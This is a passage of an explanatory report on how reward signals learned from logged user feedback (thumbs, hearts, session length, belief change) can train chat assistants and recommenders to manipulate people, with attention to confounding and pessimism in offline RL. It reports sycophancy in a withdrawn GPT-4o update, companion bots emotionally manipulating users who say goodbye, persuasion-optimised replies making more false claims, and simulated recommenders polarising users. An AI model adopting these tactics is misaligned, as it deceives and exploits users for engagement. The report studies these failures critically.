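In these conversations, the most common way of distorting reality was to agree emphatically with something the user had suggested, and outright invention was rare. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. Most of the conversations don't look like deliberate campaigns to change anyone, but a thumbs-up reward doesn't distinguish a user who was right from one who wanted to be told they were right.

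The ratings also don't show that the distortion caused the approval. Users rated whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that pushed back. People who come looking for agreement may rate any reply generously. The pattern held in every subject area, so it can't be explained by people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about software.

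Developers rarely train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, a reward model that estimates which of several responses people would prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers selected 360 artificial prompts that were especially likely to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude write 32 responses to each. They then used the preference model to pick the best response from larger and larger sets of candidates. The share of disempowering answers among those picked barely changed as the sets grew, though it should have risen if the model favoured such answers or fallen if it penalised them.

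The prompts were not typical of real use, and the grading model sometimes gave different labels to responses with no apparent difference. Still, the result suggests that the other things a preference model learns can offset, but not reverse, the pull of user approval.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT. The update gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more influence by adding a reward signal based on them. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

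OpenAI thinks the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check. That fits the preference-model result, in which other parts of the reward seemed to offset user approval. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effects. The episode is therefore a plausible example of how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can change a model, but it doesn't show how much of the change they caused.

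The release is better evidence of how such a problem goes unnoticed. Beforehand, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because these measures looked good. A model that has learned to please people will tend to pass a test that relies on the same signal as its reward.

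In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from earlier that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help against flattery that people tire of, but it would be less useful against a false belief that the user never discovers is false. Counting reward over a longer period also creates a separate problem, discussed below. Other quick reactions, including the "love" reactions Meta used in the chat system described earlier, have the same weakness as thumbs.

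### Replies to a goodbye

Session length and the number of follow-up messages can increase even if the user doesn't approve of the replies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations contained a farewell such as "goodbye" or "talk to you later". Farewells therefore give a system that learns from such records a recognisable point at which its reply could prolong the session.

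The researchers then audited six companion apps, which offer artificial friends or partners. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged a few messages and said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies to these goodbyes were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. On the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, none were. We can't tell from the audit why the apps replied as they did. A company might have trained its model on engagement or instructed it to play a clingy character, and on some of these apps users create the characters themselves. Either way, the apps' own logs presumably contain many manipulative and ordinary replies to goodbyes, and an algorithm needs examples of both to compare them.

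De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The bot answered with one of six randomly chosen replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral goodbye in that experiment was slightly different from the one in the first.

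| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

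The replies were assigned at random, so the extra time was caused by the reply and not by differences between the people who received it. An algorithm trained on these results with time or messages as its reward would always choose the "one more thing" reply, and it would rank even the arm-grabbing reply above a polite goodbye.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger made people write more but didn't keep them in the conversation longer. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of these users repeated that they wanted to leave. A reward that counts messages scores "You can't stop me" the same as a friendly question.

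Rewarding return visits might be an improvement, because it would probably discourage grabbing and pleading, which made people much more likely to say they would quit (last column of the table). But the "one more thing" reply kept people longest and did not increase their intention to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. These were stated intentions about a fictional app, and real users might tire of hearing the same reply every evening. If they don't, a reward for return visits would still favor the most effective tactic.

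Such a reward could also favour dependence. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude compulsively, even about whether to shower or eat first, and who dismissed therapy or family as inadequate. They did not establish that Claude had made these people dependent. But users like these come back often, so a system rewarded for return visits would earn more reward if it had more of them. The reward could also undervalue the referral to a friend in the invented log, which may be the best thing for a worried user but brings in the fewest minutes.

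### Rewarding a change of mind

Services seldom record what people believe, but a political campaign could easily ask them before and after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with British adults and used the answers as a reward. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

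The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a person would move by the end, given the conversation so far. This prediction is close to a Q-value, except that it is based on how conversations in the log usually continued, not on the best possible continuation. In new conversations, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. The reward model was trained only on recorded conversations, and the researchers tested the system on people who were not in them.

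Choosing the replies predicted to be most persuasive moved people an extra 2.3 points on average with two openly available models. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this added only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

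The selected replies tended to contain more factual claims, about one extra per conversation in the open models, but the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. The reward for belief change favoured large amounts of information and did not penalise errors.

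This is the best direct evidence that a reward model trained on recorded conversations can increase influence over real people. Whether the influence was manipulative depends on the conversation. People would have good reason to object if an invented statistic changed their minds, but little reason if accurate facts did.

### How far ahead the reward counts

All these tactics can pay off within a single conversation. Others cost something now and bring in more later, so they are worth learning only if the training gives enough weight to the future. In the invented log, suppose a discount factor $\gamma$ applies to the step after a worry. Raising the worry is then worth

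$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times \gamma \times 20 = 2 + 10\gamma$$

minutes, which beats a plain answer only if $\gamma$ is above 0.3. With $\gamma$ at zero, as in one-step training, the tactic is worth just 2 minutes.

But an engineer can't judge the horizon from $\gamma$ alone. If the service credits the first reply with the length of the whole session, a one-step algorithm will assign raising a worry a value of 5 minutes, because the reward already includes what happened later. A reward for the user coming back next month covers an even longer period, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

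For a recommender, the later gain can come from making users easier to satisfy. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define user tampering as a recommender changing people's opinions or preferences to get more engagement later. In their causal diagram, recommendations affect the user's interests, which affect later clicks, and this path creates the incentive to tamper. They say a system actually exploits tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's interests.

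In their simulation, a recommender chooses 30 articles in a row for a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Based on studies of social media, the researchers built in a rule that articles from the opposing side make partisan users more partisan.

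Showing this user a right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks on average. Suppose it also adds 2 percentage points, an invented figure, to the chance of a click on every later left-wing article. It would then take 15 left-wing articles to make up the loss, so the trick is worth using early in a run of 30 but not near the end. If later clicks are discounted by the factor of 0.9 that Matveev and colleagues used for music, the later gains would add up to only 0.18 clicks, even if the session never ended. The factor would have to be about 0.94 for those gains to make up the loss.

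The simulated recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It first showed left-wing and centrist articles to identify the type of user. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, although they were unlikely to click on them, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, articles they already liked. The same pattern appeared with types of user absent from its training.

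A much simpler recommender got about as much reward by choosing sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever had done best. So a recommender didn't need to tamper to get a high reward, but training repeatedly produced ones that did. A small advantage in reward can be enough to cause this, because the algorithm maximizes total reward regardless of how it is obtained.

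The simulation doesn't show that real recommenders do this. The researchers built in the polarising effect, and the recommender learned by practising on simulated users instead of from a log. They used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy eventually, a guarantee large systems can't rely on. Researchers later used simulated users who could be gamed to study a similar question about chat models.

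### Watch time on YouTube

YouTube has used a system with some of the same features. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender that chooses among millions of videos. It learned from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown and viewers' responses, such as clicks and watches. Its training credited each recommendation with the discounted reward from everything the viewer did afterwards, so in principle it could have learned to change viewers in ways that increased their later watch time.

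The way it handled old data made this harder. The algorithm gives each logged recommendation a weight,

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of making that recommendation in that situation and $\beta$ is the old recommenders' probability. If the old ones showed a video to 1 in 100 such viewers and the new one would show it to 1 in 20, the entry counts five times. A full correction would multiply these ratios for all the later steps too, but the product quickly gets out of hand. Ten steps with a ratio of five already give a weight of nearly 10 million. Chen and colleagues therefore corrected only for the current recommendation and ignored differences in the later ones.

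As a result, a recommendation gets credit for what followed under the old recommenders, not for what could follow under the new one. In the invented log, this method would assign no more value to raising a worry than to giving a plain answer, at least until a new log recorded what happens when the system worries users and then reassures them at length. Q-learning can find the 12-minute strategy without a new log.

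Matveev and colleagues tried keeping the ratios for several later steps, which makes the correction more accurate but doesn't help discover the strategy in the invented log either. If the new policy always reassures worried users, the logged sessions that ended in a referral get a weight of zero, and no session shows reassurance after a raised worry. Only the users who left after 4 minutes still count, so the estimate falls to 2. Two systems with the same log, reward and discount can still differ in which manipulative strategies they can find.

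YouTube's live results don't settle whether any such influence occurred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists a 0.85 per cent gain in viewing time from one part of the system, a further correction that accounts for YouTube showing several videos at once. This correction helps the system choose a better set of videos, which could raise viewing time without changing anyone's tastes. To test for sequential influence, YouTube would have to train two versions of the same recommender, one counting only the response to the current recommendation and the other also counting later responses, and compare how far viewers' own choices shifted under each.

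## Separate causes from coincidences in the log

The 12-minute estimate for worrying a calm user depends on the 900 people who arrived worried and stayed 20 minutes for reassurance. The log does not record why they were worried. If whatever worried them also made them stay longer, people whom the system worries may leave much sooner.

A hidden cause like this is called a confounder. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of road conditions, which affect both how drivers brake and how likely they are to crash. In a log that omits road conditions, hard braking is correlated with accidents, and an algorithm might learn that braking is dangerous.

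Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seeing from doing. Seeing gives $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s, a]$, the average outcome in the entries where the logging policy happened to choose action $a$ in situation $s$. Doing gives $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s, do(a)]$, the average outcome if someone imposed that action on everybody in that situation. The bias from confounding is the gap between them:

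$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s, do(a)]$$

A new policy chooses its own actions, so its reward depends on what those actions cause. Ordinary offline training estimates the reward that accompanied such actions in the log. A larger log makes that estimate more precise but does not remove the difference between the reward observed with an action and the reward the action causes.

### When worrying users gains less than the log suggests

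Suppose the people who arrive worried have real trouble, such as a sick child or an unpaid bill, and the trouble is what keeps them talking for 20 minutes. People whom the system worries have no such trouble and would stay only 7 minutes. Raising a worry is then worth

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 7 = 5.5$$

minutes instead of 12. Nothing in the log contradicts the higher figure, because no session contains a raised worry followed by long reassurance.

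The tactic still beats a plain answer, but only slightly, since the break-even point is 6 minutes. The table shows what would happen if the trained policy were used with 10,000 calm users.

| How long users stay once the system has worried them | Value of raising a worry | Change in total minutes, compared with plain answers | Users the system worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.5 | −5,000 | 5,000 |
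| 6 minutes | 5 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 7 minutes | 5.5 | +5,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 minutes | 12 | +70,000 | 5,000 |

The policy behaves the same way in every row because it learned from the 20 minutes in the log. Confounding can therefore lead to attempts at manipulation that benefit the service little or even harm it, while just as many people end up worried. These attempts still fit the working definition because the policy learned to make them from the estimated reward.

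An analyst can calculate the break-even point without knowing $v$, the number of minutes that users stay once the system has worried them. If a share $p$ of users become worried, the rest leave after $m$ minutes and a plain answer is worth $b$, the tactic pays off when

$$v > \frac{b - (1-p)\,m}{p}$$

In the invented log, the 20-minute figure could be 3.3 times too high before the tactic stopped being worthwhile. The log has one comparison between users the system had worried and users who arrived worried. Both groups stayed 6 minutes after a referral. But a referral ends the session quickly whatever the user's trouble, so this is little evidence of how long each group would stay for reassurance.

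### How much real logs exaggerate

Advertising provides some of the best evidence on the size of such errors, because companies often run experiments as well as keeping logs. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 large experiments on Facebook. In each, a randomly chosen control group could not see the campaign, which gave a reliable measure of its effect. The researchers then tried to estimate the same effect without the control group. Among the remaining users, they compared those who had seen the ad with those who happened not to, and adjusted for more than 5,000 recorded features of each user.

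| Outcome | Median increase in the experiments | Estimate with machine-learning adjustment | Estimate from matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Facebook chooses whom to show an ad partly by predicting who will respond, and it uses details of each ad auction that it does not normally store. Many people who saw an ad and then bought something would have bought it anyway. Gordon and colleagues attribute the resulting error more to the missing data than to the models. A chat system that tries to persuade people when they are already likely to agree would leave the same kind of log, making its attempts look more effective than they were.

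The better of the two methods exaggerated the median effects by a factor of 2.9 to 4.8. If the 20 minutes in the invented log were exaggerated by the same factor, the tactic would gain a little at 2.9 and lose at 4.8. Ad effects and session lengths are different quantities, so this only illustrates that errors of a realistic size can determine whether a tactic works.

### When worrying users gains more than the log suggests

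Confounding can also hide a tactic that works. In a different invented log, the old system raised worries only with users who were about to leave, which it guessed from their slow typing. Nobody stored the typing speed. Only 10 per cent of these users became worried, and the rest left after 2 minutes. The estimated value of raising a worry is then

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3.8$$

minutes, so a policy trained on this log would answer plainly. Suppose that among calm users at large, half would become worried and stay 20 minutes for reassurance, while the other half would leave after 4. The true value would be 12. An engineer who trained on this log and got a harmless policy would have learned little about whether the tactic works. The break-even formula misleads here too, because $p$ and $m$ come from the same unusual users. It suggests that worried users would have to stay more than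 32 minutes.

The cause may even be in the company's records. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, show how confounding can affect recommenders even when the log contains everything they used. In their example, a team spends a day basing recommendations on two features of the user, then drops one because it isn't worth the extra work. The next model ignores that feature but learns from the day when it still influenced recommendations. In their simulation, the click rate falls, then recovers a day later, when the log comes from the simpler system. If two versions run side by side and learn from a shared log, confounding keeps hurting the simpler one's performance for as long as the comparison lasts.

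When the feature is on record, engineers can correct for it by averaging over its values $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s, do(a)] = \sum_x \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s, a, x]\, P(x \mid s)$$

They would estimate the value of raising a worry separately for slow and fast typists, then weight each estimate by how common that group is. This would fail in the invented case even if the service had stored typing speeds, because the old system never raised a worry with a fast typist.

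### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta trained a chat assistant on predicted "love" reactions, or hearts, and it learned from a coincidence. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of replies, and tended to do so when a conversation ended on a good note. In the reward model's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart.

The end of a pleasant conversation can lead to both a goodbye and a heart, so finding them together does not show that saying "bye" makes users give hearts. The trained models still said it more often. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compares three versions that differ only in how much weight their training gave to predicted hearts.

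| Weight on predicted hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Hearts in live tests | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | baseline | baseline |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% | −16% |

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. One reply to a user's greeting said how nice the chat had been and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight kept saying goodbye to a user typing gibberish.

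The live tests assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each, so the training very probably caused the increase in hearts. But the goodbyes can't explain much of it. Even if saying "bye" really doubled the chance of a heart, adding it to another 2.1 per cent of replies would raise the number of hearts by only about 2 per cent, not 28. The researchers think the training mainly made the tone more cheerful. The reward model had apparently learned to favour both a cheerful tone, which did increase hearts, and goodbyes, whose link to hearts was largely a coincidence.

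Checking the reward model beforehand would not have revealed the difference. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so training had not rewarded them for saying "bye" at the wrong moment. A reward model can predict reactions to ordinary replies very well and still be wrong about replies that a policy has learned to write because they score well with that model.

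The evidence behind Meta's choice of hearts may also be confounded. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Each increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of being active. The researchers adjusted for factors such as the number of first-day prompts, but people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

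The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a system that influences people could do a lot of harm. But the live tests counted only hearts, not what users came to believe or did afterwards, and nobody asked users whether they would object to a cheerful tone learned to win hearts. An unnecessary goodbye is annoying rather than manipulative. The case shows that training on logged reactions can change how real people react, partly through habits no designer chose, but not that the system manipulated anyone.

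### Passing and lasting causes

The methods for dealing with hidden causes all replace the missing information with an assumption, and one important assumption is how long the cause lasts. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) calls a confounder memoryless if it arises afresh at each step, like a doorbell that interrupts a chat, and global if it stays the same throughout, like an illness or a debt. The trouble that keeps worried users talking is global, because they have it before the chat starts and still have it when the system reassures them.

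A lasting cause can make the algorithm's estimates wrong even if it didn't affect the logging policy's choices. Suppose the old system had chosen between reassurance and referral at random. The 20 minutes would then be right for people who arrive worried, but still wrong for those whom the system worries, because the label "worried" covers people with and without real trouble. Kausik and colleagues prove that in such conditions, the error of a standard method for estimating a policy's value from repeated Bellman updates can grow in proportion to the length of the interaction, even with unlimited data.

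If the hidden cause never changes during a session, they show that an algorithm can get round the problem by sorting sessions into groups that behave alike and estimating values for each group. Each session must be long enough to reveal which group it belongs to, and the invented sessions, with only one or two steps, are far too short.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, describe a way to test on the log the assumption that confounders are memoryless. The analyst checks whether earlier events help predict what happens next, once the current situation and action are known. If they don't, then under some technical conditions any confounder that affected the actions must be memoryless. If they do, the analyst can add recent history to the description of the situation. When the main concern is a lasting trait and the log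 fails the test, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against relying on their method and suggest collecting better data.

The invented log would pass this test for referrals, because worried users stayed 6 minutes after a referral no matter how their worry began. The test can't be applied to reassurance, because the log contains no user whom the system first worried and then reassured. A log can therefore pass even if a lasting cause distorts the estimate for that combination, which is the one that makes the tactic look worthwhile.

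### Limiting how strong a hidden cause can be

An analyst who can't identify the hidden cause can still assume a limit on how strongly it affected the logging policy. The usual limit is a number $\Gamma$, which is at least 1:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\pi(a \mid s, u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi(a \mid s, u)\big)}{\pi(a \mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\pi(a \mid s)\big)} \le \Gamma$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the logging policy chose the action in that situation, and $\pi(a \mid s, u)$ is the same frequency for people with a hidden trait $u$. If $\Gamma$ is 1, the trait made no difference to how often the policy chose the action. In the original invented log, the system raised a worry with 4 per cent of calm users, which is odds of 1 to 24. With $\Gamma$ at 2, the odds for calm users with any given trait must lie between 1 to 48 and 1 to 12, or between 2 and 7.7 per cent.

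This limits how unusual the 400 users who heard a worry can be. Half of them became worried. If the system raised a worry with every calm user, between 26 and 74 per cent could become worried. The tactic would then yield between 8.2 and 15.8 minutes, assuming that worried users stay 20 minutes.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou's method chooses the policy with the best worst case. Here that policy would still worry every calm user, because 8.2 is more than 5. A hidden trait would have to change the odds more than elevenfold before a plain answer could be better. The limit $\Gamma$ also doesn't change the 20 minutes, because it restricts how the old system chose its actions, not why people were worried when they arrived.

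Any limit of this kind also rules out the case in which the old system raised worries only with users who were about to leave. In that case, all other users had zero odds of hearing a worry, which no finite $\Gamma$ permits.

The log doesn't determine the right value of $\Gamma$, but Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest judging it against recorded variables. In lung cancer prevention, for example, they think it very unlikely that any unrecorded variable matters more than whether the patient smokes. A chat service could leave out a feature it stores, such as the time of day, and see how much the odds change.

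Even weak confounding leaves an error that more data can't remove. Kausik and colleagues construct two environments that produce identical logs, but in which the same new policy earns different total rewards. If the maximum reward is 1 for each of $H$ steps, the totals differ by $2\varepsilon H$, where $\varepsilon$ reflects the strength of the confounding. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 and 20 steps, the difference is 2 out of a possible 20.

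### Comparing worlds that fit the same log

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, train several models that all reproduce the log but make different guesses about what it leaves out. They call the disagreement between these models delphic uncertainty. They measure it as the variance of an action's Q-value across the models, and subtract a multiple of it during training:

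$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_w\big(Q_w(s,a)\big)$$

Two such models fit the invented log equally well. In one, users the system has worried stay 20 minutes for reassurance, so raising a worry is worth 12. In the other, they stay 7 minutes, so it is worth 5.5. A plain answer is worth 5 in both. The variance of the two values for raising a worry is about 10.6, so the penalty brings the estimate of 12 below 5 only if $\lambda$ is more than about 0.66, and the engineer has to choose $\lambda$. More sessions of the same kind would not reduce the difference between the models. Ordinary pessimism about rare actions would not remove the error either, because the 20-minute figure comes from 900 sessions.

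Pace and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of sepsis treatment. The simulated doctors knew whether a patient had diabetes, but the log did not include this information. The models disagreed most about vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the only treatment that the missing information confounded. The disagreement grew as the confounding got stronger and did not shrink with more data.

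The researchers also tested their method on records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays, after removing up to 14 facts about each patient. With all 14 removed, it scored 62.2, compared with 59.3 for conservative Q-learning without the penalty and 59.6 for imitation. With none removed, it did about as well as conservative Q-learning. These scores are estimates from the records, since nobody treated patients according to the learned policies.

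The method can only detect disagreement among the models someone has trained. If every model assumes that all worried users are alike, they will all give the same wrong estimate of 12 minutes.

### Substitutes for the missing information

Other methods use recorded variables as substitutes, or proxies, for a hidden cause. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses past and current observations as proxies when the logging policy used information missing from the log. In a chat log, a user's opening message and the pauses between messages might indicate whether the user is in real trouble. The method estimates functions of the recorded variables that give the right average value without identifying the hidden cause. For this to work, the proxies must carry enough information to distinguish the hidden states, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that nobody can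 verify this from the data.

An instrumental variable changes which action the system takes, but affects the outcome only through that action. Suppose a chat service sends some users to an older version when its servers are busy, and that version brings up worries more often. If busy periods were unrelated to users' troubles, comparing them with quiet periods would help reveal the effect of bringing up a worry. But lonely people may use the service mainly in the evening, when the servers are also busy, and then the comparison would be misleading.

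*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information* addresses systems such as video recommenders, whose users know things the log does not contain. It proposes the person's previous action as the instrument and tests the idea in a simulation. The assumption looks doubtful in conversation, because what someone typed a minute ago often reflects a mood that also affects how long they stay.

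Liao and colleagues combine several logs, each of which may contain an instrument or proxy that the others lack. This can identify effects that no single log could. It requires knowing which causal relationships are the same in every log and where the new policy will run. A company with logs from several countries or products would have to judge this before pooling them.

### Randomising the action

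If the system chooses its actions at random, no hidden trait of the user can influence them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used randomisation on Douyin, a Chinese video app, and a related app. The apps offer users a small bonus for watching an advertisement, and the policy sets the amount. The offers continue until the user declines one or reaches a limit, usually between 6 and 20 offers in about an hour.

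While collecting the logs, the apps randomly changed the amount that the existing policy would have offered for each request. Two logs, with about 200 million and 400 million transitions, contain changes of up to 50 per cent in either direction. A log of about 50 million transitions from the related app contains changes of up to 70 per cent. The researchers checked whether background information that the policy could not use was linked to the amount offered. After they accounted for the information the policy did use, the largest remaining correlation was 0.066.

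They used such logs to train a policy, with the help of a model of how users respond. In a live test with more than 10 million devices in each group, it earned 7.96 per cent more net profit per user than an offline-trained policy without this model. The total cost of the bonuses did not change significantly, so the gain came from distributing them differently. In a later test, a policy without the model earned 6.56 per cent less than the new one. Their measures of whether users kept coming back did not change significantly. The bonus is an open offer, so this is not an example of manipulation, although users may not realise that the app sets the amount for each of them.

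Even here, a coincidence can look like influence. In records of 100 users, people became more willing to click after accepting their first offer, and less willing later. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a short "excited stage" followed by fatigue. But since a refusal ends the series, only people who accepted the first offer reach the next one. They would probably accept more often than average even if the first offer had not excited anyone. Randomising the amounts does not rule this out, because users still decide whether to accept.

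Randomisation also provides evidence only about the actions that were tried. The researchers trained a model to predict results using only offers within 20 per cent of the usual amount, then tested it on the rest of the log. Its average error in predicting advertising revenue rose from 30 to 99 per cent.

Randomizing a bonus usually risks no more than a wasted payment or a declined offer. To learn whether users stay 7 or 20 minutes after being worried, a chat service would have to worry calm people on purpose and then reassure some of them at length. This would harm people to measure the harm, and it would put the complete manipulative sequence into the log.

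Better causal estimates do not necessarily make the trained policy safer. They protect users from a tactic that doesn't work, such as worrying people who would then stay less than 6 minutes. But if those people would stay 7 minutes, correcting the tactic's estimate from 12 to 5.5 still leaves it above the estimate for a plain answer. And where confounding had hidden the tactic's effect, correcting the estimate from 3.8 to 12 would lead the next policy to adopt it. In the investment game of Dezfouli and colleagues, the trustee trained on games with random repayments, which left almost no room for confounding, and it still learned to win people's trust and then betray it.

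## Work out what pessimism blocks and what it lets through

Most offline algorithms include pessimism. They lower the estimated value of actions the log has little data on, or they keep the new policy close to the logging policy. Engineers add pessimism mainly for performance, because without it the algorithm tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. Pessimism can also protect people, since the log has little data on a tactic nobody has tried. But the two steps of the strategy in the invented log appear 400 and 900 times, so we have to calculate whether a penalty would block it.

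### Why untried actions look good

Suppose the invented log also contained 20 unusual replies, each tried once with a calm user. Each has a true average of 5 minutes, the same as a plain answer, but single sessions vary around that with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If the variation follows a normal curve, the highest of the 20 recorded times will be about 8.7 minutes on average. An algorithm that picks the highest estimate would use that reply with every calm user. If the service had tried each reply 400 times, the highest average would be only about 5.2 minutes.

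The policy and the errors in the value estimates come from the same data, so the policy leans towards actions whose estimates happen to be too high. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this a spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* The largest errors tend to belong to actions with few examples.

The log has no data to limit the value estimates for actions missing from it, known as out-of-distribution actions. Suppose the system could also tell worried users that their friends can't be trusted, which it never did in the log. A neural network will still give this reply a value, perhaps 25 minutes because the wording resembles reassurance. The maximum in the Bellman update is then 25 instead of 20, which increases the estimate for raising a worry from 12 to 14.5. Nothing corrects the error in offline training, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative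 Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

Kumar and colleagues measured such errors by comparing predicted and actual rewards for a simulated hopping robot on three datasets. Training two value networks and using the lower prediction, a common precaution, still overestimated the reward by 3.7 million to 26 trillion. Their own method underestimated it by 7 to 43.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

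Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step of an interaction and subtract a penalty $\Gamma$ from every estimate:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\hat{V}(s')\big] - \Gamma(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{V}(s')$ is the penalised value of the best action in the next situation. The penalty must, with high probability, exceed the estimation error for every situation, action and step at once. When situations and actions fit in a table, the penalty can shrink as the number of examples $n$ grows. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a version proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many examples halve the penalty.

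For the invented log, take a penalty of $60/\sqrt{n}$ minutes.

| Action | Examples | Penalty | Value after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried: reassure | 900 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Worried: refer | 300 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Calm: answer plainly | 9,600 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Calm: raise a worry | 400 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

The last value is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 18 - 3 = 8$. Pessimism cuts the estimate for raising a worry from 12 minutes to 8, but a plain answer has a value of only 4.4 minutes, so the policy still raises a worry with every calm user.

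If the old system had raised a worry only 36 times, with the same mix of outcomes, the penalty would be 10 minutes. The value would fall to 1.0 and the policy would answer plainly. The tactic wins when

$$11 - \frac{60}{\sqrt{n}} > 4.4$$

which takes at least 83 examples. That number depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

| Penalty in minutes | Examples of raising a worry needed for the tactic to win |
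|---|---|
| $30/\sqrt{n}$ | 20 |
| $60/\sqrt{n}$ | 83 |
| $120/\sqrt{n}$ | 372 |

An engineer who tunes the penalty to get more reward also sets how rare a harmful tactic can be before the penalty blocks it. A larger penalty would block helpful replies too, because a helpful reply with the same counts and minutes as a harmful one gets the same score.

### Conservative Q-learning, term by term

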